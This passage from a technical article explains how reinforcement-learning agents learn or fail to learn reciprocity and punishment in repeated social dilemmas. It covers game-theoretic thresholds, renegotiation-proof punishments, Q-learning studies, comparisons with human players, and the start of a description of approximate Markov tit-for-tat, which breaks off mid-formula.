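# Learned reciprocity and punishment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

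## Repeated dilemmas, punishment threats and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents act in one environment and each learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agents' interests often conflict only in part. For example, two sellers both profit when prices are high, but each could profit more for a while by undercutting the other. If every agent takes the private gain, all end up worse off than if all had held back.

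According to game theory, selfish players can cooperate when they meet repeatedly and a player who betrays the other loses more in later meetings than the betrayal gained. Reciprocity is the habit of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Punishment, in economists' stricter sense, lowers a player's later payoff in response to that player's departure from an established path of play. It deters a departure when the player would not gain overall, counting all later payoffs. Research on learned reciprocity and punishment concerns agents that acquire such responses through training, either unaided or with some help from the learning rule's designer.

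### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The simplest model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

So a player earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), 4 under mutual cooperation, 1 under mutual defection and 0 when exploited. One convenient way to read the numbers is that everyone starts with 1, and that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 4. Whatever the other does, then, defecting is better by exactly 1, and yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 4. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, a Nash equilibrium being a set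 of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. (Much of the literature labels the mutual-defection payoff P, for "punishment". That is only the name of a cell. A player who defects in every round punishes nobody in the sense above, because nothing the other does would change the treatment.)

Repetition matters because players can base later moves on earlier ones. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes a repeated game as one in which the rules stay the same and only the history changes, along with the number of rounds left if the game is finite. A last round that both players foresee is enough to prevent cooperation. Both defect in that round because their moves can't affect any later ones. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

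Theorists therefore mostly study games without a known last round and weight later payoffs by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a payoff t rounds away is multiplied by γ^t. γ can represent patience or the chance that another round takes place. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, for instance, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents in a game with a small probability of ending at every step. A payoff of x in every round forever is worth x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ).

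A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made this strategy famous. With a permanent trigger strategy, often called "grim trigger", a player cooperates until someone defects and defects from then on. With win-stay lose-shift, or "Pavlov", a player repeats their last action after a good payoff (5 or 4) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

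The strategies differ most after a mistake. Suppose two win-stay lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The defector gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the victim gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. After the same mistake between two tit-for-tat players, the victim copies the defection while the defector copies the victim's earlier cooperation, and each player alternates between 5 and 0 until another mistake breaks the cycle. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated the evolution of mixed populations of probabilistic strategies under mutation and selection, and reported that win-stay lose-shift was unexpectedly successful.

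How patient must players be for a threat to work? Take the permanent trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns 4 for ever, worth 4/(1 − γ). A player who defects earns 5 once. From then on the other defects for ever, the best reply to which is to defect too, so the rest of the stream is 1 per round. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

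Multiplying by (1 − γ) gives 4 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{5-4}{5-1} = 0.25.$$

The numerator is a defector's immediate gain, and the denominator is the gap between the temptation payoff and the payoff under punishment. A harsher punishment widens that gap, so cooperation requires less patience. A shorter punishment requires more patience. If the players defect together for one round and then return to cooperation, the defector gains 1 now and loses 3 a round later, so γ must be at least 1/3. Win-stay lose-shift produces this one-round punishment and has the same threshold.

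Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects gains 1 immediately and loses 4 in the next round, when the opponent copies the defection. This holds regardless of earlier play. Deterrence requires 4γ ≥ 1, so the threshold is again γ = 0.25.

### Three tests of a threat

The weakest requirement for a threat is that it deters. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. Two permanent-trigger players with γ of at least 0.25 meet this condition because neither gains by defecting first. But a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that no player would want to carry out, since in equilibrium no player ever has to.

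A pair of strategies is subgame-perfect if, after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Two tit-for-tat strategies are not subgame-perfect when γ is above 0.25, because the victim of a single defection would do better to cooperate than to retaliate and start a cycle of alternating defections.

Papers on learning agents differ somewhat on whether a pair of tit-for-tat players is an equilibrium of the repeated game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists the pair among the notable Nash equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that it is not an equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. Foerster and colleagues are right under the Nash definition, because unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat both earn 4 per round against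 tit-for-tat as long as nobody makes a mistake, so both are best responses. Lerer and Peysakhovich's objection has force if players make mistakes or if the equilibrium must be subgame perfect, because the two responses can then earn different payoffs.

The permanent trigger strategy is subgame-perfect because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever and can do no better than defect too. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, nevertheless found it implausible. If the players can talk, either one can propose that they ignore the defection and continue cooperating, and both would gain by agreeing. If both players foresee this, the threat of permanent punishment does not deter defection.

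*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006), a set of lecture notes, gives an example of how the chance to renegotiate later can undermine cooperation earlier. Two players play a game twice. The game has a good equilibrium worth 3 to each player, a bad one worth 1 to each, and an outcome worth 4 to each that is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by deviating. The players can sustain the 4 in the first round by threatening to play the bad equilibrium in the second. But if they can confer again before the second round, they will choose the good equilibrium whatever happened in the first, so the threat no longer deters deviation and they cannot sustain the 4.

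A continuation equilibrium is the play that a pair of strategies prescribes from some history onward. Farrell and Maskin formalised the objection by defining a subgame-perfect equilibrium as weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria is better for both players than another. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same condition, which they called internal consistency. The permanent trigger fails this condition because its continuations include both permanent cooperation and permanent defection, and both players are better off under cooperation.

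Cooperation survives the stricter test if the punishment takes a different form. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply on the same problem by Farrell and Maskin (1989), the offender must cooperate while the victim defects. This penance gives the victim 5, more than the 4 of normal play, so the victim has no reason to agree to cancel it. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again. With the payoffs above, a single round is enough. Defecting in the first place or refusing the penance gains the offender 1 at once but loses 4 a round later, so the condition is again γ ≥ 0.25. This agrees with van Damme's (1986) earlier result in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that, when players are patient, the punisher can always profit from carrying out the punishment.

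| Strategy, used by both | After one defection | Deters if γ is at least | Victim would carry it out | Both would gain by cancelling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | they take turns defecting | 0.25 | no, if γ > 0.25 | yes, if γ > 0.25 |
| Permanent trigger | both defect for ever | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | both defect once, then cooperate | 1/3 | yes | yes |
| Penance | offender cooperates once against a defecting victim | 0.25 | yes | no |

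The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case in this respect, since it contains an outcome that hurts one player and rewards the other. Farrell and Maskin's general theorem requires something of the kind in any game. To sustain a payoff pair (v₁, v₂) among patient players there must be, for each player i, a pair of actions under which i's best possible cheating payoff is below vᵢ while the other player gets at least as much as in normal play. (Thirty years later Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in the proof and repaired it under slightly more demanding conditions; the penance above does not depend on the theorem, because one can check it directly.)

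Punishment threats are harder to sustain in markets. When two firms selling identical goods compete on price, a price war costs the punisher as well as the punished. Farrell and Maskin found that if the firms don't randomise their prices, only the zero-profit outcome is renegotiation-proof. If they do, they can keep the full monopoly profit only if each receives at least almost a third of it. In their model where firms choose quantities instead of prices, each firm's share only has to be more than a ninth.

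### Agents that learn by trial and error

All of this concerns players who can work out their strategies in advance, whereas a reinforcement learner has to learn one by acting. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards the agent receives if it starts in that state and follows the policy. The agent tries to learn a policy with high value.

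In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a natural choice of state is the pair of actions from the last round. In Foerster and colleagues' setup, a policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The familiar strategies are particular settings of these probabilities. In the table, CD means "I cooperated, the other player defected".

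| Policy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that cannot observe the past cooperates with the same probability whatever happened before, so it cannot reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich make the same point about more complex games, where a policy that rewards past cooperation with future cooperation must keep some record of whether cooperation happened. Memory makes reciprocity possible but does not make it likely, because always defecting remains an equilibrium.

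One large family of learning methods works by estimating the worth of actions. Q(s, a) stands for the discounted reward that an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, the Q-learning rule corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The bracket is the difference between the target (the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action) and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 30, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Both players cooperate again, so the agent receives 4 and returns to the same state. If cooperating still has the highest estimate there, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, and the estimate rises to 30.1. When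 there are too many states for a table, a neural network stores the estimates.

Against a partner who always plays tit-for-tat, repeated corrections of this sort bring the learner's estimates after mutual cooperation to 40 for cooperating and 37.4 for defecting. Defecting gains 1 now but loses 4 in the next round, which is discounted to 3.6, so its estimate is 2.6 lower. A learner that picks the action with the higher estimate will therefore cooperate without having the threat of punishment explained to it.

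A learner has to try both actions to compare them, which is why learners explore. The usual method, epsilon-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. In a social dilemma, some of these random actions are unprovoked defections. They show the learner how its partner reacts, but they are also the kind of accident that tit-for-tat handles badly.

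Policy-gradient methods dispense with the estimates as a guide to action and adjust the policy itself. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two agents' policies (the five probabilities, say, or the weights of a network) and V₁ is the first agent's expected discounted reward, the agent takes a small step of size δ in the direction in which its own reward rises fastest:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

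In most environments nobody can compute this gradient exactly, so the agent estimates it from sampled play. It makes an action more probable when the rewards after that action were higher than usual, and less probable when they were lower.

The formula treats θ₂ as a constant, although the second agent is changing it at the same time. An agent that learns this way is called an independent learner, or a "naive learner" by Foerster and colleagues. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the assumption as a form of bounded rationality, in which each agent treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about the other's learning. As the other agent changes, an estimate that was once correct may become wrong, and the usual guarantees that Q-learning converges to the right answer no longer apply.

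Two agents that learned by playing each other are called a co-trained pair. To find out what they have learned, experimenters often switch off learning and exploration, then test the frozen policies against each other or a new partner. They can also train a new agent against a frozen policy to find out whether a selfish agent could learn to exploit it. A response that looks like a firm threat in a frozen policy may be one the agent would abandon after a little more training.

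Agents in these experiments seldom fail to cooperate because they are too impatient. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of 0.5 or higher. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per time step, so a reward 100 steps away keeps more than a third of its value. If such agents fail to cooperate, the reason must lie in how they learn.

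### Dilemmas with many moves

In a matrix game, an agent defects by choosing the action "defect". In other settings, defection is usually a series of actions over time. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to model this. These are Markov games, in which the players' joint actions in each state determine their rewards and the probability of moving to each next state. Each player may observe only part of the state. Cooperation and defection are then properties of whole policies.

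To define the dilemma, one takes a set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting. One lets a policy from either set play a policy from either set, and records the long-run payoffs: R when two cooperative policies meet, P when two defecting ones meet, and T and S for the defector and the cooperator in a mixed pair. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, the four numbers satisfy

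- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that cooperating together beats taking turns at exploitation;
- T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear"), so that there is some reason to defect.

The payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0 meet all of these conditions and create both greed, the motive to defect against a cooperator, and fear, the motive to defect against a defector. Leibo and colleagues also count games with only one of these motives as social dilemmas. In a strict social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

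Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, a game studied by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player after two hits. Hitting the other player earns no reward, but removing them leaves all the apples to the one who remains. Leibo and colleagues measured how often each policy used the beam, and classed policies below a lower threshold as cooperative, those above a higher threshold as defecting, and those in between as neither. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid thresholds by calling policies cooperative when they maximise the two players' total reward. They call a game a social dilemma when no such policies form an equilibrium. Their definition suits symmetric games, where an equal split is the obvious choice, but works less well where the players could reasonably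 disagree about how to share.

Many later experiments use the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed for a 5 × 5 grid. One player is red and the other blue, and red and blue coins appear at random positions. A player collects a coin by moving onto it and earns 1 point whatever its colour, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

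A rough calculation shows that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that half the coins are red, and that when both players want a coin, each has an even chance of reaching it first. Two players who take only their own colour average 0.5 points each per coin. Two who try to take every coin average 0, because their gains and the losses they inflict cancel out. If one tries to take every coin and the other takes only its own colour, the greedy player averages 0.75 and the restrained one −0.25. These payoffs have the same order as the 5, 4, 1 and 0 in the table. Reciprocating is harder, though, because no single action counts as defecting. An agent has to notice that the other took the wrong coin, remember it after the coin is gone, and retaliate by crossing the grid to take coins it would otherwise have left.

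Two recurring questions in work on these games are whether learning agents discover punishments and whether those punishments last. The agents' policies can represent punishment, but retaliation often benefits an agent only because it changes what its partner later learns to do, and an independent learner's update contains no term for that effect. Once two agents cooperate reliably, they rarely visit the states in which one has just defected, so the part of the policy that holds the threat gets little further training. When exploration does lead them there, the victim may find that forgiving yields a higher return than retaliating, in which case learning alone can remove the threat.

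## What independent learners do in repeated dilemmas

Pairs of independent learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when they can remember the last round and put a high weight on later payoffs. Foerster and colleagues gave such agents the exact gradient of their own discounted payoff, which eliminated sampling error. The agents averaged −1.98 points per round over 50 training runs, in a game where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Agents that estimated the gradient from sampled play reached the same average.

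### The value of a memory-one policy

The first agent's five cooperation probabilities are x₀ for the opening round and x_CC, x_CD, x_DC and x_DD for later rounds. The second agent's are y with the same subscripts. Each agent labels outcomes from its own side, so CD for the first agent is DC for the second.

The agents choose independently, so the four outcomes of the opening round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD from the first agent's side, have the probabilities

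$$p_0 = \bigl(x_0y_0,\;\; x_0(1-y_0),\;\; (1-x_0)y_0,\;\; (1-x_0)(1-y_0)\bigr).$$

The same products give the chances of moving from one outcome to the next. Each row of the matrix M below starts from one outcome of the last round:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}
x_{CC}y_{CC} & x_{CC}(1-y_{CC}) & (1-x_{CC})y_{CC} & (1-x_{CC})(1-y_{CC})\\
x_{CD}y_{DC} & x_{CD}(1-y_{DC}) & (1-x_{CD})y_{DC} & (1-x_{CD})(1-y_{DC})\\
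x_{DC}y_{CD} & x_{DC}(1-y_{CD}) & (1-x_{DC})y_{CD} & (1-x_{DC})(1-y_{CD})\\
x_{DD}y_{DD} & x_{DD}(1-y_{DD}) & (1-x_{DD})y_{DD} & (1-x_{DD})(1-y_{DD})
\end{pmatrix}$$

With the payoffs used so far, the first agent's rewards for the four outcomes form the column r₁ = (4, 0, 5, 1). Its expected reward t rounds after the opening is p₀Mᵗr₁. Discounting and adding up gives a geometric series of matrices, which has a closed form:

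$$V_1=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p_0M^t r_1 = p_0\,(I-\gamma M)^{-1}r_1,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The second agent's value V₂ is the same expression with the rewards (4, 5, 0, 1). Two tit-for-tat players get 4/(1 − γ) each, as they should. An independent learner moves its five x's in the direction that raises V₁ and treats the y's as constants.

### The missing incentive

Suppose that the second agent cooperates half the time, whatever happened before. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 4, so the first agent's expected reward in any round is 1 − p + 4 × 0.5 = 3 − p, where p is its own probability of cooperating in that round. Cooperating more can only lower this reward. If the first agent also starts with a probability of one half in the first round and after every outcome, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds. The derivative of V₁ with respect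 to the probability of cooperating after any given outcome is then −γ/(4(1 − γ)), which is −6 when γ = 0.96. The gradient therefore points towards defection after every outcome, including mutual cooperation.

Now suppose the first agent reciprocates mildly, cooperating with probability 0.65 after the other has cooperated and 0.35 after the other has defected. Against the same partner, it still cooperates half the time overall and earns 2.5 per round, as before. But the partner's incentives change. Cooperating still loses the partner 1 immediately, but it now raises the first agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × 4 × 0.96, or about 1.15, to the partner. If the partner keeps learning until it always cooperates, the first agent will earn 4.35 per round.

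Reciprocating increases a learner's return only by changing the partner's policy. The independent learner's gradient leaves that change out, and the remaining terms push both the 0.65 and the 0.35 down. Foerster and colleagues' own learning rule adds a look-ahead correction for this. Independent learners do respond to existing reciprocity. If the partner's chance of cooperating is higher by more than 1/(4γ), about 0.26, after cooperation than after defection, cooperating gives the higher return and the gradient favours it. But neither learner is rewarded for creating that gap.

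Some punishments increase an agent's return against a partner whose policy stays fixed. If a win-stay lose-shift partner has just exploited an agent, retaliating restores cooperation after one round, while cooperating earns 0 and lets the partner keep defecting. A patient agent exploited by a tit-for-tat partner does better to forgive. So if independent learners keep any punishment, win-stay lose-shift is a more likely candidate than tit-for-tat.

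### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues studied independent learners in games where both cooperation and defection take some skill. Their agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action, with two hidden layers of 32 units. In Gathering, the apple game with the removal beam, they varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam heavily when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences mostly emerged early in training, and later changes in beam use were almost always increases.

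Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other and recorded the payoffs. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive player did better than a peaceful one, because the two aggressive players took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are within it. The wolves made more joint captures when the radius was wider or the bonus for capturing together was larger. They learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other.

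The agents' discount factor also mattered. A higher one, which makes agents more patient, produced more defection in both games. In Gathering, removing a rival brings no immediate reward but lets the agent collect apples uncontested later, so a patient agent values it more. Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the threshold calculations for repeated games, but it does so only if a defector has later retaliation to fear. Where apples grew back fast enough, even the patient agents did not learn to attack, because one player could not have collected all the apples even without a rival.

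Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to how hard each behavior is to learn, since hitting a moving opponent is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Training on a larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games. They suggest that in Gathering, the extra experience helped agents more with dodging than with aiming.

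These 2017 results come from very small networks that chose actions from the current view alone. An agent could not respond to an attack once signs of it had left its view, so the experiments are better evidence of which behaviour is easy and profitable to learn than of punishment. Foerster and colleagues later used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in the Coin Game. Even with this memory, their independent learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately.

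### How Q-learners can reach win-stay lose-shift

Research on the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma has produced more precise findings. In this game, a Q-learner with one round of memory keeps only eight estimates, one for each of the two actions after each of the four outcomes, so an experimenter can read its strategy directly from these estimates.

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained independent Q-learners in this game in 1996, with a range of exploration schedules and function approximators. Foerster and colleagues cite that work as consistent with their finding that independent policy gradients do not lead to cooperation. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that Sandholm and Crites did not vary the game's parameters, and these matter a great deal.

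*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can leave mutual defection. It studies self-play in a strict sense, where both players use and update a single table of estimates. In the simplest case, the players never explore. They start out defecting after every outcome, and the result depends on optimistic initial estimates.

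With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 10 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 40. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth about 24.2. The proof requires the initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to be between 10 and 24.2. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 24.2 and 40 and must exceed the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

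For example, let the estimates after mutual defection be 20 for cooperating and 22 for defecting, and after mutual cooperation 30 and 32.

1. Both players defect, and the estimate of 22 sinks towards 10. Once it falls below 20, they cooperate after mutual defection.
2. After mutual cooperation they still defect, because 32 is more than 30. They now alternate between the two outcomes, and the 32 sinks towards 24.2.
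3. Once it falls below 30, they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The estimate of 30 then rises towards 40 and they keep cooperating.

The final policy is win-stay lose-shift, provided that γ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for its one-round punishment. The players started out always defecting and never visited the outcomes in which only one of them defected. Their estimates for those outcomes were therefore never updated, so they still defect after them. The proof explains how cooperation can develop when the threat of punishment is present from the start, but it doesn't show agents learning to punish.

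When the players explore, they also visit the other outcomes, and the guarantee weakens. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, for small enough exploration and learning rates, the players reach either win-stay lose-shift or the intermediate strategy of step 2 with high probability. The intermediate strategy, which they call "lose-shift" and Kasberger and colleagues call "win-shift lose-shift", cooperates only after both players have defected, so two players using it cooperate in half the rounds. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation was more likely with smaller exploration and learning rates, and never appeared with an exploration rate of 0.2. A deep Q-network that had first trained against a random player also moved from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift.

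Equilibrium analysis helps explain why learners arrive at this strategy and not tit-for-tat. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) looked for strategies that are optimal against a copy of themselves after every outcome, so that a Q-learner's estimates can settle there. Always defecting qualifies under all conditions, win-stay lose-shift and the permanent trigger qualify under some, and tit-for-tat does not qualify. A follow-up, *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021), extends the analysis to strategies with two rounds of memory.

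Initial estimates can decide which equilibrium the learners reach if exploration is low, but heavy early exploration can erase those estimates. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, tested this in a game without a dilemma, where cooperating is always the better move in a single round. When agents began with fully random play, all 1,000 pairs learned to cooperate unconditionally, whatever their initial estimates. When they began with only 2% exploration, 999 of 1,000 pairs whose initial estimates favoured win-stay lose-shift kept that strategy, and 993 of 1,000 kept win-shift lose-shift when their estimates favoured it.

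The proof by Bertrand and colleagues depends on the shared table, which makes both players switch in the same round. If separate learners switch at different times, the first to cooperate meets a defector and lowers its estimate for cooperating. Separate learners can still succeed, and *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, links their cooperation to random fluctuations in the learning process. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the agents in that study cooperate most of the time and play mostly win-stay lose-shift on average, but they keep moving between several strategies. This movement makes it hard to call their threat to punish defection settled.

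Cooperation doesn't prove that a threat of punishment sustains it. Q-learners with no memory can't punish defection, but they can still reach partial cooperation for some payoffs and exploration rates, according to work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza that Bertrand and colleagues cite. Cooperation among Q-learners that set prices may likewise not depend on such a threat.

### Q-learners compared with people

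Kasberger and colleagues identified the strategies that pairs of Q-learners learned in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and compared the learners with people who had played the same games in laboratories. Defecting against a cooperator always paid 50, mutual defection 25, and cooperating with a defector 12. The reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. In the main experiment, each learner kept the same partner throughout and chose its action based only on the previous round. Training continued, with exploration declining, until neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds or a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then froze the policies and had each of the 1,000 pairs per version play 1,000 more rounds.

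The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, Q-learners first and people second.

| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was significant in eight. They also punished differently. With a discount factor of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, variants of tit-for-tat and the trigger strategy accounted for 83 to 95% of the estimated human strategies. The Q-learners hardly ever learned the trigger strategy. At R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64% of them learned win-shift lose-shift, 10% learned win-stay lose-shift and 6% learned tit-for-tat.

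Win-shift lose-shift is a poor candidate for a punishment because it answers mutual cooperation with defection. It also fails to deter defection. At R = 48, two players who use it alternate between payoffs of 48 and 25 and average 36.5, while a player who always defected against it would average 37.5. Kasberger and colleagues trace win-shift lose-shift to the first steps of the route that Bertrand and colleagues describe. After mutual defection, both learners lower their estimates of defection's value at about the same time, try cooperating, and stop exploring before they find out what else would earn more. More pairs get caught in this cycle of cooperation and defection when the discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.95, which explains why cooperation at R = 48 falls.

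With more exploration, the learned strategies follow the incentives more closely. Kasberger and colleagues measure exploration by how many times random exploration alone is expected to visit each entry in the table. This number was 20 in the main experiment and up to 1,000 in others. In the four versions with high discount factors and R of 40 or 48, win-stay lose-shift became more common as exploration increased, and it was the most common strategy at 100 visits or more. With 1,000 visits and a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-learners cooperated slightly more than people did at both values of R.

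At R = 32 and the same discount factor, the extra exploration reduced cooperation from 38% to about 8%, and 92% of the learners always defected. Win-stay lose-shift is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium with these payoffs, although Kasberger and colleagues say it is. A defector gains 50 − 32 = 18 and then loses only 32 − 25 = 7 in one round of mutual defection, so the punishment is too weak at any discount factor. The learners who cooperated after little exploration had probably not tested their partners enough to find this out. The one-round punishment deters defection at discount factors of 2/3 or higher when R = 40, and of about 0.09 or higher when R = 48.

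Learners may not find a punishment strategy even when it is strong enough to sustain cooperation. With R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.90, both win-stay lose-shift and the permanent trigger are equilibria, yet the same increase in exploration cut cooperation from 39% to about 20%.

The two studies of Q-learning disagree somewhat on the other settings. Kasberger and colleagues' main experiment started from estimates well below the value of permanent mutual defection, which violates Bertrand and colleagues' first condition, yet some pairs still learned win-stay lose-shift. Five other sets of initial estimates, some of them optimistic, produced broadly the same mix of strategies. So the conditions in the proof are sufficient in its simplified setting, but separate learners who explore can learn the strategy without meeting them. The results on learning rates are harder to reconcile. Bertrand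 and colleagues found that small rates help cooperation, but in Kasberger and colleagues' most favourable games, about 70% of agents always defected at the lowest rate, 0.05, compared with about 20% at the higher ones. The studies differ in their initial estimates, their exploration schedules and whether the players share a table, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

Having a fixed partner affected the kind of punishment learned more than any of these factors. Human subjects usually change partners between repeated games, so Kasberger and colleagues also trained Q-learners in groups of ten with random rematching. Cooperation stayed below 10% except where the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift and win-stay lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on the trigger strategy, which learners with a fixed partner had almost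 never acquired. Training also took longer in the larger groups, and Kasberger and colleagues do not establish how much of the difference is due to the longer training.

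## Building tit-for-tat from trained policies

Independent learners rarely discover tit-for-tat, because their updates don't credit them for the effect of retaliation on a partner's learning. A programmer can instead train one policy to cooperate and another to play selfishly, then write a fixed rule for switching between them. This punishment is designed, whereas Q-learners that arrive at win-stay lose-shift by exploring discover punishment, because training alone leads them to defect after a defection. Experiments with a designed punisher can show that a threat of retaliation works on a partner, but not that agents would learn to retaliate on their own.

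Researchers designed agents that punish before deep reinforcement learning. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, Crandall (2014) gave his agents a few ready-made strategies and let them learn which one earned the highest payoff. His "leader" strategies play their part in a target solution. If the partner deviates from it and does enough harm, the leader keeps the partner's payoff as low as it can until deviating has left the partner worse off by a set margin. Crandall assumed that both players know every payoff and transition probability in advance, which limits the method to games small enough to write down and solve.

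Lerer and Peysakhovich removed much of that limit with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, which uses trained neural networks where Crandall used computed solutions.

### From two policies to a threat

In two rounds of self-play, a pair of agents learns a selfish policy when each receives its own reward and a cooperative policy when each receives the sum of both rewards. Self-play trains both players at once, so the agent also learns how a cooperative partner would act.

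The agent begins a game with the cooperative policy. After each step it compares the partner's actual action a₂ with the action a₂ᶜ that the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner. The partner's gain from the departure is

$$d = Q_2(s,a_1,a_2) - Q_2(s,a_1,a_2^{C}),$$

where Q₂ is the partner's expected discounted reward if both players cooperate from the next step on. The agent adds each d to a running debit B. While B stays at or below a threshold T, it keeps cooperating. Once B exceeds T, it looks for the smallest number of steps k such that

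$$V_2^{C}(s) - V_2^{(k)}(s) \;\ge\; \alpha B.$$

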